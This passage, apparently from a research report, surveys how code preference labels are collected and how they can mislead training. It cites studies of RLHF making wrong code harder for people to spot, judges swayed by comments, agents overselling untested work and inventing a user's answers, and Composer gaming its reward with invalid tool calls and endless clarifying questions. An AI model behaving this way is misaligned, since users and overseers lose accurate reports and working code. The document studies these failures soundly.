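The most detailed measurement of cost and accuracy comes from Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, has 1,219 pairs of Python programs for which an automatic check had already established the better one:

- For correctness (660 pairs), one program was a human-written solution and the other had failed EvalPlus's enlarged test suites.
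- For efficiency (352 pairs), one program needed fewer processor instructions.
- For security (207 pairs), one program contained a weakness that an automatic analyser had found, and the other was a repaired version that the analyser accepted.

The team employed 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority decided. A pair that they called equal earned half a point. The published scores and margins are enough to work out how often the majority chose the wrong program:

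| Criterion | Better program chosen | No winner | Worse program chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

Security has the lowest score, mostly because the developers saw no difference between the programs. When they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time. A tie wastes money but produces no preference pair, so it can't teach the model a wrong preference. The efficiency labels are worse for training, because about 22% of the pairs with a winner favor the wrong program, compared with 7% for correctness.

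Adding labellers helps only when most of them would be right alone. If each of three people independently chooses correctly with probability p, the majority is correct with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

If three developers judge independently and each is right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. But if each has only a 30% chance of spotting a security flaw, the majority spots it 22% of the time. For that kind of flaw, one security specialist is more useful than a vote among generalists.

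The developers' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. None reported low confidence on any of the three criteria, and they were more confident about security than efficiency.

### The cost of a label

Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so three developers spent 23.4 minutes in total. They were quicker on correctness (6.8 minutes each) than on efficiency and security (about 9), partly because they could test for correctness by hand. Liu and colleagues estimate that each pair cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage.

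At that rate, 100,000 pairs would take 39,000 hours and cost $610,000. Few experienced programmers work for the minimum wage, though, and at $60 an hour the cost would be $2.34 million. These programs were also mostly short and self-contained, and a coding agent's changes to a large project would take longer to judge.

Some paid labelling yields no usable preference. To collect general preferences, Liu and colleagues had one model write eight solutions to each of 309 tasks and showed developers the two that differed most. Only 145 of the resulting pairs had a winner that none of the three labellers contradicted.

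Because labelling by hand is expensive, developers look for pairs that need no labeller. Some pairs come from the history of software projects, on the assumption that a program is usually better after a change than before it. Others come from having a strong model revise a weaker model's code. Liu and colleagues built about 62,000 pairs in these two ways. *Themis* (2026) describes a set of more than 350,000, drawn from project changes and from model-written answers, some with deliberately inserted bugs. Labelling that many by hand would cost over $2.1 million at the CodePrefBench rate. The assumption about project changes can fail, though, because a change may introduce a bug or simply suit one project.

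CodePrefBench also tested language models as judges, but those results are now dated. The best model of 2024 scored 68.9% on correctness, compared with the developers' 84.9%. Several models scored above 97% on security, perhaps because an analyser that looks for known patterns had selected the weaknesses. Newer studies of judges mostly test whether a model can predict which program people will prefer, which is a different skill from finding the correct one.

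### When programmers disagree about taste

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, tried to measure taste separately from error. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solve the same problem but differ only in the number of comments, the division into small functions, the computing resources needed, or readability. For each pair, three experts from a pool of 73 were told what the difference was and rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option.

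Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. If they had picked numbers at random, they would have differed by about 1.94. They agreed most about readability (1.49) and least about comments (1.93), where their ratings were almost as far apart as random ones. Haste may explain some of the disagreement, since the experts rated a pair about every 40 seconds.

Raters also disagreed for reasons other than taste. One problem was to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The first program tried every combination, which becomes impractical as the number of items grows. The second was much faster but returned only the total value, although the problem also asked for the chosen items. The experts' ratings were 3, 2 and 1. Which program is better depends on whether the user needs the list and how many items they have, and the raters had to guess the number.

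At the study's rate of €14 an hour, three ratings of taste cost about €0.47, because nobody had to establish whether the programs worked. More ratings can average out independent errors, but they don't resolve differences in taste. Suppose two thirds of programmers prefer program A, with few comments, and one third prefer B, with many. A reward model fitted to their votes will have σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 2/3, so it scores A higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. The code model then learns to favour A for everyone, including the third who wanted B. In a survey for the same study, 25 software engineers confirmed that the right number of comments also varies from project to project. A general vote can't show how many comments a particular project needs, but the user's instructions or the surrounding code often can.

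Mokhova and colleagues also asked five language models for ratings and measured how far each was from the experts' average. Qwen3-Coder-30B was closest, at 1.25 points, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.49. GPT-5-mini was 1.85 points away, even though its overall mix of high and low ratings was the most like the experts'. These figures don't show that any model agrees with the experts better than the experts agree with each other, because it is easier to be close to an average than to one person's rating. The experts rated one pair 5, 1 and 1, so they differed from each other by 2.67 points on average, but a model that answered 2 would be only 0.33 points from their mean.

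The models' preferences were also unstable. In a simpler test, each model chose between two programs and then chose again with the order reversed. GPT-5-mini picked the same program both times in 63% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Several open models always chose by position. Mokhova and colleagues also asked the models to choose between descriptions of the programs, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting". The three commercial models chose the code that matched their preferred description in only 25–35% of cases, so they usually picked the kind of program whose description they had rejected. Newer models may be steadier, but a developer who uses a model to label preferences should at least check each pair in both orders.

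### Votes inside the editor

Paid labellers judge responses to other people's requests, while users of two public platforms vote on responses to their own. Voting takes far more effort on one platform than on the other.

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension of the same name for the code editor VS Code. As a programmer types, the extension shows two suggested completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower one, and accepting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. The programmer can also ignore both and keep typing. The extension randomises the order of the completions, and it waits until both are ready so that a faster model gains no advantage.

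In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension had served more than 4.5 million suggestions, so well under 1% led to a vote, and the votes may overrepresent easy cases or particular kinds of user. The median vote came 7 seconds after the suggestions appeared. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that users considered both completions, but 7 seconds allows only a glance compared with the 6.8 minutes that the CodePrefBench developers spent judging correctness. A vote therefore shows which completion looked more useful at that moment. Later edits and other feedback from ordinary use can help show whether the code survives.

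The resulting ranking of models was almost unrelated to the rankings from three test-based benchmarks, with correlations from −0.15 to 0.10 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Its correlation with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers in conversation, was 0.62. Each comparison covers at most ten models, so these figures are rough.

Programmers' votes may differ from benchmark results because programmers value things that tests miss, such as code that is slightly wrong but easy to fix, or because they judge too quickly to notice bugs. The tasks also differ. Algorithm problems dominate many benchmarks but made up only 18% of the work in Copilot Arena. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on those problems with votes on ordinary website and server code, 31% of the head-to-head win rates shifted by more than about 17 percentage points.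 Under 7% shifted that much between Python and other languages. So the kind of task explains at least some of the gap between votes and benchmarks, but the study can't show how much comes from voters overlooking mistakes.

### Votes after running both programs

BigCodeArena gives voters more information to judge by. A user types a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the platform runs both in a sandbox. The user can click through the resulting website or game, edit the code and ask for changes before choosing one program, a tie or "both bad".

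| | Copilot Arena | BigCodeArena |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two completions of their own code | Two running programs |
| Votes analysed | 11,604 | 4,731 |
| Voters | 1,642 unpaid users | Unpaid public users and 15 volunteer experts |
| Time taken | Median of 7 seconds to vote | 30 seconds or less using the program in 72% of recorded sessions |
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking | 0.62 | 0.68 |
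| Correlation with test-based benchmarks | −0.15 to 0.10 (three benchmarks) | 0.43 (one benchmark) |

The platform collected about 14,000 conversations in five months, from just over 500 internet addresses. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run. They had required their 15 experts to hold conversations of that length, so the experts may have cast a large share of these votes.

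Both platforms advertised in open-source communities and offered users nothing but free access to models in return, so their voters are people who like trying new models and may not resemble programmers in general. The 15 experts were highly educated (seven had doctorates), but only four reported a year or more of experience with JavaScript or TypeScript. Web design was the largest category of requests, at 36%. Running the program matters a great deal for such voters, because they can judge a web page even if they can't judge its code.

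To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years of experience ran the programs from 470 of the conversations and voted again without seeing the original result. One agreed with the original vote in 80.4% of cases and the other in 86.0%, and they agreed with each other in 83.2%. Agreement was much closer than Mokhova and colleagues found, although the two studies aren't directly comparable, since BigCodeArena's programs often differed in whether they worked at all. Many of the disagreements arose when both programs ran but responded differently to input or errors, and the voters had tried different things.

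Agreement still doesn't prove the votes are correct. Two people who each spend 30 seconds on a program can easily miss the same fault, because they can run the code without knowing which inputs to try.

### How well models predict the votes

Zhuo and colleagues used the votes to test model judges. Each judge was given the request and both programs, and predicted whether the voter had preferred A, preferred B or called a tie. It did this once with the code alone and once with the results of running it, including screenshots.

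Thirteen of the 15 models predicted the votes better when they had the results. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and that of the best judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. On requests for diagrams, where the picture matters most, Qwen's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 76.5%. The other two models, both versions of InternVL3, got worse, with the larger falling from 57.3% to 46.8%.

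*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) used the same votes to test ways of improving a judge. A smaller Qwen model predicted 60.4% of the votes when it just compared the two programs. Accuracy was lower, at 48.1–55.0%, with several existing methods that had the judge write a list of criteria and score each program separately. When the judge instead compared the programs on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%. It reached 66.3% with the full method, which also discards any criterion on which the verdict changes with the order of the programs and gives the judge written guidance on what voters tend to value.

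Much of the gain came from the guidance, since adding it to the simple comparison, without any criteria, was enough to reach 64.4%. The guidance makes the judge better at predicting voters, but it would also make the judge overlook any faults that voters habitually overlook. Li and colleagues tested only open models, and the strongest closed ones may do better. Even so, 66.3% is well below the 80–86% agreement between the two programmers and the original voters, so such a judge is a noisy substitute for a second person.

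### Help for the people who label

Labellers who run the code can see what happens on the inputs they try, and a model that reviews the code can suggest where else to look. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that wrote comments on faults in ChatGPT's code for the people rating it. Its training relied on programs with deliberately inserted bugs, so OpenAI knew which faults a good comment should mention.

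OpenAI reported that CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also invented some. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. An invented bug may lead a labeller to reject a correct program that they would otherwise have chosen.

A bug invented by the reviewing model does less harm when the labeller can easily check the comment. The labeller can check "This returns 5 for [5,5,3]" in a few seconds by running the program, but checking "This may not be secure" could take an hour and require knowledge the labeller lacks. Asking the reviewing model for an input that triggers each fault would therefore remove many invented bugs.

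Current models review code much better than CriticGPT did, but they still miss flaws. In the November 2026 experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents that reviewed their own insecure code named the specific flaw in about 70% of cases. That is encouraging compared with the CodePrefBench developers, who saw no difference between most of the secure and insecure programs. However, the tasks were different, and a reviewer that already knows the code is insecure has an easier job than one that must also recognise safe code.

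Review comments can also be hard to judge. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, three experts sorted 60 comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Pairs of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, agreed with one expert on 72%, close to the highest rate between any two experts. Measured against the experts' majority label, the model's most common mistake was to label a real bug as a suggestion.

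People and models also tend to miss different faults, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro. This is a reason to have a person and a model review the same code before either sees the other's verdict, since a labeller who reads the model's comments first may not look for faults they don't mention. However, the recent studies measure the quality of the comments, not whether reading them helps labellers choose the better program more often.

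## When preference training favours code that only looks correct

Random labelling mistakes do limited harm, because they tend to cancel out over many pairs. But a labeller who misses a bug tends to choose the program that looks better, so these mistakes are biased in the same direction. A model trained on these choices can learn to write code that looks right but isn't.

### How a wrong program gets the higher score

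Suppose a user wants the second largest distinct value in a list, and a labeller has to choose between these two programs:

```
def f(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

```
def second_largest(values: list[int]) -> int:
    """Return the second largest distinct value."""
    ordered = sorted(values)   # repeated values end up together
    return ordered[-2]         # so this skips the largest
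```

The first program is plain and correct. The second has helpful names and comments, but it returns 5 for [5,5,3].

Let d be the probability that the labeller notices the error and so picks the correct program. A labeller who misses it picks the polished program with probability q. The wrong program therefore wins with probability

(1 − d)q.

If d is 0.3 and q is 0.8, the wrong program wins 56% of the time.

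Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time. It gives each program a positive strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If the score r is the logarithm of s, this is the same as the formula σ(r(A) − r(B)) used in RLHF. When A wins a share P of the comparisons, the fitted scores differ by

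r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

For the two programs above, the wrong one scores higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. It comes out ahead whenever (1 − d)q is more than a half, which means whenever

d < 1 − 1/(2q).

With q at 0.8, labellers have to notice the error more than 37.5% of the time for the correct program to score higher:

| Chance of noticing the error (d) | Wrong program wins | Wrong program's score minus correct program's |
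|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | +1.39 |
| 0.3 | 56% | +0.24 |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 32% | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | 20% | −1.39 |

Training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal end point of training is a model that gives each answer A with probability proportional to

π₀(A) × exp(r(A)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either program. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.24 makes it write the wrong program about 11 times as often as the correct one. DPO aims for the same end point, so it has the same problem.

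However, the example leaves out programs that are both polished and correct. Such a program would beat the plain one 80% of the time. It would also beat the polished wrong one 65% of the time, if labellers notice the error in 30% of cases and otherwise guess because both programs are equally polished. These labels therefore still reward correctness, and training on them favours polished, correct programs when the model can write them. The danger is greatest on hard tasks, where a model can learn to polish its code much more easily than it can learn to get the answer right.

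Careful labellers are probably above the threshold for short programs, since the developers in CodePrefBench rarely chose the incorrect program. Quick votes and votes on long programs may fall below it. The value of d can also fall during training if the remaining errors are the ones people find hardest to notice.

### An experiment with student programmers

In the best-known experiment on this risk, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning made a code model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to programming problems from APPS, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

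The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they designed a substitute. In a pilot study, their evaluators mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. They therefore gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest APPS tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model had passed.

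This substitute predicted people's verdicts fairly well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. The correlation for the full set of APPS tests, about 34 per problem, was 0.49.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs written by the model before and after reinforcement learning. All had experience with Python and had passed a trial round that removed careless or dishonest evaluators. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

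| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that evaluators approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely rose. The figures for wrong programs that evaluators approved cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase in these approvals doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

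Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either, because the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten made more mistakes than before, but with so few students the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues read the programs and the students' explanations to see what had changed. Before reinforcement learning, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of a student's three to five tests, even though the model had no access to them. The later programs also had fewer of the errors students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

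The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more branching. In one pair, the earlier program put its main check in a separate function, where the mistake was easy to find. The later program used nested loops and conditions, so the students relied on their tests, all of which it passed. But it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

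The researchers tried to detect flawed programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing here, although probes of this kind had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

In another run, the researchers rewarded the model only when its program passed all the APPS tests. The share of correct programs rose, and the students accepted wrong programs much less often than after training on two tests. Their confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was correct. This suggests that basing the reward on only two tests caused much of the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't generally make mistakes harder to spot.

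The programming experiment trained on two tests that stood in for human judgement, not on human preferences as the paper's title suggests. It therefore shows that when the check used in training resembles the one people use later, the errors that survive training are the ones people tend to miss. It doesn't show what the code model would have learned from a reward model built from programmers' choices.

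The difference matters most for the finding about readability. The two-test reward did not depend on how the code looked, so the model lost no reward for writing tangled code. Real labellers can see the code and often prefer the readable version, so training on their preferences might have pushed the model the other way, towards neat programs with hidden mistakes.

### What the critics found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found problems that the original paper doesn't mention. The most serious ones affect the other half of the experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories. The software cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer in about 88% of cases. The reward model that scored the answers was not given the story, so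 it could reward a convincing argument but could not check it.

The critics repeated this part of the experiment with full stories, a newer model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% during training, whereas it hadn't improved in the original setup. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the training on code, but they found a milder version of the same fault there. The software cut off every prompt after 384 tokens, which removed the end of about 30% of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens. This limit favoured dense code, because longer programs risked being cut off, so it could explain some of the loss of readability. Even so, they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults accounted for most of the effect on code.

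Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately built flaws into the rewards to imitate supervisors with limited time and information, and had never rewarded or asked for deception. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, though they accepted that the largest AI companies had the resources to avoid it. The reply defends the experiment as a study of flawed supervision, but it is less convincing as a defence of the paper's claim that its methods are standard practice, since few developers would knowingly train a model on problems it can't fully read.

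The main result for code probably holds, and the contrasting run is the best evidence for it. If that run used the same length limits, which seems likely, the limits can't explain why students accepted so many more wrong programs when the model was trained on two tests than when it was trained on all of them. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it comes from ten students and one small model from 2024, and nobody has repeated the programming experiment with the faults fixed.

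The critics accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They doubt only that this experiment shows how often that happens in ordinary practice.

### Comments, names and other surface features

Unlike the two-test reward, a reward model can be swayed by how a program looks. Liu and colleagues tested this with the preference models they had trained for CodePrefBench. These models read two programs together and choose one, instead of scoring each separately. The researchers had removed comments from the training data and the test pairs, partly because they suspected model-written comments could make faulty code sound right. They then put the comments back into the test pairs.

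Accuracy on the 660 correctness pairs fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model, or about 26 more mistakes, and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another, or about 41 more. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on efficiency and security hardly changed.

Training on data that included comments gave mixed results. When the test pairs also included comments, the first model's accuracy on correctness fell to 52.1%, close to chance. The second model's accuracy on correctness rose slightly to 60.5%, but its accuracy on security dropped from 91.8% to 79.2%.

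One possible reason is how the pairs were built. A person wrote the correct program in each pair and a language model wrote the wrong one, so the comments may have made the judge, also a language model, more likely to prefer the wrong program. If so, the result reflects a preference for model-written text more than an effect of comments in general. But that preference would still matter in training, where a model writes all the programs.

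Tests of judges that haven't had special training show similar weaknesses. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took correct and incorrect human solutions to 200 contest problems in each of five languages. They asked models whether each program was correct, then made changes that had no effect on what it did and asked again. The table gives the share of wrong Python programs that three of the judges accepted:

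| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 49.0% | 48.2% | 34.7% |
| Comment implying an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 39.8% | 18.7% |
| Variable names replaced with random letters | 44.6% | 48.2% | 31.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% |

Misleading task descriptions made the judges reject more programs of every kind. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs, for example, fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. The effect of random names is more troubling for training, because the judges, like the students, accepted more wrong programs when the code was harder to read.

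Asking a judge to write test cases before giving its verdict didn't remove these effects. The judge doesn't run the tests it writes, and if it has already misread the program, it can easily predict that they will pass.

These figures may make training against such a judge look worse than it would be. The "correct code" comment also made judges accept more correct programs. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the acceptance rate rose from 64.2% to 82.8%, so the gap between correct and wrong programs stayed about the same. A correct program without the comment was still accepted much more often than a wrong program with it (64.2% compared with 34.7%). A model trained against this judge would therefore gain more from writing correct programs than from adding the comment. But it can add the comment to every program straight away, whereas it has to learn to write correct programs.

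*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) found that the instructions around the code can also sway a judge. The study kept pairs of answers unchanged and altered only the prompt, for instance by describing one answer as a refined version or by adding distracting text. Such cues raised accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. The largest change for a GPT-based judge came from a distraction, which cut its accuracy at choosing the better set of tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. A code model can't normally edit its judge's prompt, but an agent's summary often reaches the judge along with its code, and the agent could learn to put such cues there.

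None of these experiments trained a code model against the biased judge. Evidence that a model picks up such a bias comes from outside code generation. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained a reward model on votes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The model trained against that reward model wrote longer but worse answers.

Rogero recounts a stranger case from 2026, in which a reward model that OpenAI had built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it began mentioning these creatures, and the habit spread when OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models. A habit of adding confident comments to code might go unnoticed for much longer, because such comments stand out less than goblins.

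The calculation at the start of this section suggests two kinds of remedy. Developers can lower q by making programs look alike before labellers compare them, for example by removing comments and reformatting the code. If this lowered q from 0.8 to 0.7, the threshold for d would fall from 37.5% to about 28.6%, and labellers who notice 30% of errors would then favour the correct program. But comments are part of the product, and labellers who never see them can't penalise false ones.

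Developers can also raise d by showing labellers what the programs do on an input that exposes the error. This is usually the better remedy for functional errors, but it does not help with faults that no available input reveals.

### Agents that overstate their own success

A coding agent reports on its work as well as writing code, and users often rely on the report. Suppose an agent writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`, runs it on [1,2,3] and tells the user that the function works, including for lists with repeated values, which it never tested. A user who reads only the closing message may prefer this confident claim to an honest account of what the agent tested.

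In August 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research organisation Transluce, measured how often agents make claims like this in real work. Transluce calls the behaviour overselling. An agent oversells if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the session record supports. The accurate version must also have been available to the agent, so a mistake it had no means of catching doesn't count.

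The definition covers three kinds of claim:

- The agent presents something as working when it never checked it.
- The agent reports success and leaves out errors that appeared during the session.
- The agent describes work or tests that never took place.

Claude Opus 5 judged each session by comparing the agent's statements with the commands it had run and the results it had received. Transluce refined the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions and compared its verdicts with a small set of human labels. When the judge rated a case severe, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against the verdict and could overturn it.

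| Source of the sessions | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own work | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

*SWE-chat*, a public collection of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, contains roughly 86 sessions with severe cases. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as releasing untested code while claiming to have tested it.

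In one of them, a user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent made up an answer each time and saved the results as the user's decisions, in a file that other agents would follow. The user found out only after seeing the summary, and asked where the answers had come from.

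In a typical mild case, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working", although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. The link was probably there, and the user could check at a glance.

The 34.7% counts every session with at least one unsupported claim, even if the claim concerned a side issue or the agent corrected it later, so it isn't the share of sessions that ended with a false report. Long sessions also had more chances to qualify. On the other hand, the judge may have missed some cases, because Transluce found misleading omissions hard to detect. The judge's error rate is also uncertain because the set of human labels was small.

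The rates from the two sources differ so much that neither should be treated as typical. The users, tasks and models all differed, and the study can't separate their effects. About 78% of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer among the newest models. Transluce also advises against using its results to rank models, because developers gave different models different work.

The study doesn't establish why agents overstate their results. Preference training is a plausible cause. A labeller who sees only the closing message can't tell whether "all tests pass" is true, and may well prefer that claim to an admission that something remains unchecked. But training on test results could have a similar effect, since it doesn't reward accurate reporting. Some cases may be errors by an agent that lost track of a long session.

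False reports of this kind are easier to catch than subtle bugs. If an agent claims to have run the tests, a judge can check the session's record to see whether it did, without understanding the program. Giving labellers or judges the full record could sharply raise d in the earlier calculation for such claims.

A penalty for overselling could still teach an agent to skip tests. Transluce's instructions rightly excuse an agent that admits a specific gap, so an agent could avoid every penalty by running no tests and saying so each time. That would be honest but not very useful. To prevent this, training would also have to reward the agent for running tests.

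## Learning from developers' reactions during their work

Developers who use a coding agent react to its work without being asked. They accept or ignore suggestions, keep or undo edits, complain, paste in error messages, or repeat a request. These reactions, called implicit feedback, cost far less to collect than paid votes between paired answers, and they come from people who know what they want from their own project. However, none of them directly shows whether the code is correct.

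### What a reaction reveals about the code

| Reaction | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | The code looked useful | Fixing it is quicker than writing it from scratch |
| Keeping an edit | The user has found no serious fault | The bug hasn't appeared yet, or nobody has used the code since |
| Rewriting or undoing an edit | The user found a fault | The user dislikes the style or has changed the plan |
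| Complaining | The result isn't what the user wanted | The request was unclear, or the fault lies outside the agent's control |
| Pasting an error message | The code failed when it ran | The agent asked for the message, or the user's own change caused it |
| Repeating a request | The agent failed or misunderstood | The user wants to add a forgotten detail |
| Moving on to the next task | The result was good enough | The user hasn't checked it |

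Cursor measures a "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's changes that are still in the user's code after fixed periods (Heule and Katz, *Continually improving our agent harness*). It also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied.

Removing code is usually stronger evidence about whether it is correct than keeping it. Suppose 80 of an agent's 100 edits are correct, and users keep 76 of those 80 but also 14 of the 20 wrong ones, because they haven't noticed the mistakes. Of the 90 edits they keep, 14 (about 16%) are wrong, which is only slightly below the 20% among all the edits. Of the 10 they remove, 6 (60%) are wrong.

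Developers' reactions don't reveal a bug that nobody has noticed. If a school uses `sorted(xs)[-2]` to find the second-highest exam mark, every reaction is favourable until two pupils tie for first place and the program returns the top mark. A programmer may then correct the line by hand, but a correction made months later looks like ordinary maintenance.

Model developers also interpret the same reaction differently. Heule and Katz call moving on to the next feature a strong signal that the agent did its job. The Qwen Team, whose method comes later in this section, labels it neutral unless the user refers to the earlier result or builds on it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method for code completion. Its editor reports a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even though the user may still be reading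 the suggestion carefully.

### Rewarding accepted completions

Cursor first trained on reactions with Tab, its model for suggesting the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the idea with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

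0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. The new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1. Rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49. So the model mostly learned when to show nothing, which interrupts programmers less often. An accepted completion earns the same reward whether it is correct or wrong.

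### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Agents are harder to train this way, because a user's reaction may follow a long series of steps. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated sessions, but a simulation reproduces the computer much better than it reproduces the person using it. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company adds training on real sessions:

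1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
4. It uses the rewards to update the model.
5. It tests the new version on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and other evaluations, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

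The whole cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that the reactions concern the current model or one very close to it. Older data would go out of date, as stored preference pairs do. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a great many interactions.

Cursor ran an A/B test that gave different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%.

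These are modest gains, and Cursor is reporting on its own product. It doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If the percentages are relative and users previously kept, for example, 80% of edits, they now keep about 81.8%. The faster responses may also explain some of the drop in complaints. The measures closely resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they show that training moved the model towards its target, but not that the code has fewer hidden bugs.

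### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking in this system. One involved tool calls, which an agent writes in a fixed format to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward.

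The model probably learned this behaviour without being rewarded for broken calls. On hard tasks most valid attempts fail, so training makes valid attempts less probable. If broken calls are not penalised, they become relatively more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Asking is often right, for instance when a user wants the "second largest" number without saying how to treat ties. But the reward kept favoring further questions, however many Composer had asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

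Tab's reward also lets the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing. That suits completion, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. A user who has asked an agent for a change still needs the change, so the agent's reward must penalize inaction. Pushing the model too strongly towards editing would also be harmful. Cursor separately tests how Composer handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves the code alone when a user only asks a question.

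### Whether real users expose cheating

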